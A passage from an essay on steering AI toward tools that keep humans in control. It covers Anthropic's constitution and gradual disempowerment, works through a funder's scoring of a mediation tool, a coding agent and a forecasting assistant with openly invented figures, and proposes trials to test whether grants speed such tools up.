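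This is a powerful way to steer because one document can influence millions of conversations, and people don't have to choose a separate product. But the rule about seizing power does little against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone seizing power. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to compromise on independent thinking, because its users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

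Publishing the constitution doesn't show that Claude follows it. To test this, Anthropic could train two otherwise identical models, one with these parts of the constitution and one without, and compare them on conversations that neither had seen. It could then have two groups of people each use one of the models for a month, and compare how well they made decisions without the model's help.

### How a funder might choose

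Suppose a foundation has $5 million to spend on increasing human power (all figures in this example are invented). It can fund a mediation tool for tenants and landlords, a coding agent or a forecasting assistant. For each option, it answers the four sorting questions and scores each answer 1 if it favours human power, 0 if it is mixed and −1 if it counts against it. It then estimates how many months sooner its money would deliver the tool, and how much of that gain the market would have paid for anyway.

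| | Mediation tool | Coding agent | Forecasting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs it? | Both sides together (1) | The programmer (1) | Whoever asks the question (1) |
| Does it still need the person? | Yes, for opinions and consent (1) | Less each year (0) | Yes, to decide what to do (1) |
| Who else gains it? | Both sides equally (0) | Small teams and large firms (0) | Mostly institutions that can afford to act on forecasts (−1) |
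| Could the person manage without it? | Yes, with a human mediator (1) | Only if they can still code (0) | Yes, with worse forecasts (1) |
| Total for power | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Speed-up before the market responds | 10 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| Share of the gain that disappears | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Speed-up that remains | 8 months | 0.5 months | 6 months |
| Power total × remaining months | 24 | 0.5 | 12 |

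The mediation tool scores highest by a wide margin. The coding agent scores lowest, and it would still be last if the market cancelled none of its speed-up, because its score would rise only to 5. The coding agent might also speed up AI research in general, an effect the scores don't include.

Now suppose a landlords' association will run the mediator and choose which drafts people see. The mediator's abilities and the speed-up stay the same, but the first answer changes from 1 to −1, so the tool's total for power falls from 3 to 1 and its final score from 24 to 8. The forecasting assistant, with 12, is now the better choice.

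The example also shows a weakness in adding up the answers. The landlords' mediator still has a positive score, even though it could leave tenants worse off than having no mediator. Nobody has shown that an easy way to stop using a tool makes up for a hostile operator. The foundation would do better to pay only if control is shared, meaning that tenants help choose the operator and can see the rejected drafts.

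The four questions are therefore more useful for setting the terms of a grant than for ranking projects precisely. Funders can also use them to avoid tools that companies will build anyway or that mostly help the stronger side. The estimates of months saved are probably the least reliable part of the calculation, because they depend on what companies would have done without the grant. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest aiming for short-term speed-ups partly because the near future is easier to predict.

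### What would show that steering works

The most convincing test would be for a group of funders to list useful tools that no company was building, fund a random half of them, and record when each tool on the list first had 10,000 regular users. Counting users would keep a prototype that nobody wanted from being treated as a success. The funders should check again two years later whether the funded tools were still ahead or the market had caught up.

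A trial of whether grants make tools arrive sooner would need many tools. If arrival dates typically varied by about 12 months, a trial with 20 tools in each group could reliably detect a speed-up only if it were about 11 months or more. Detecting a four-month speed-up would require about 140 tools in each group. Few funders could afford that, so they may have to rely on less certain comparisons, such as asking forecasters in advance when each tool would arrive without a grant and comparing their answers with the actual dates.

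The effect of team benchmarks would be easier to test. Researchers could compare models from companies that had adopted a team benchmark with rival models that did equally well without a person's help. If the benchmark had changed what companies built, people should improve the results more when working with the first group of models, including on tasks the benchmark never covered.
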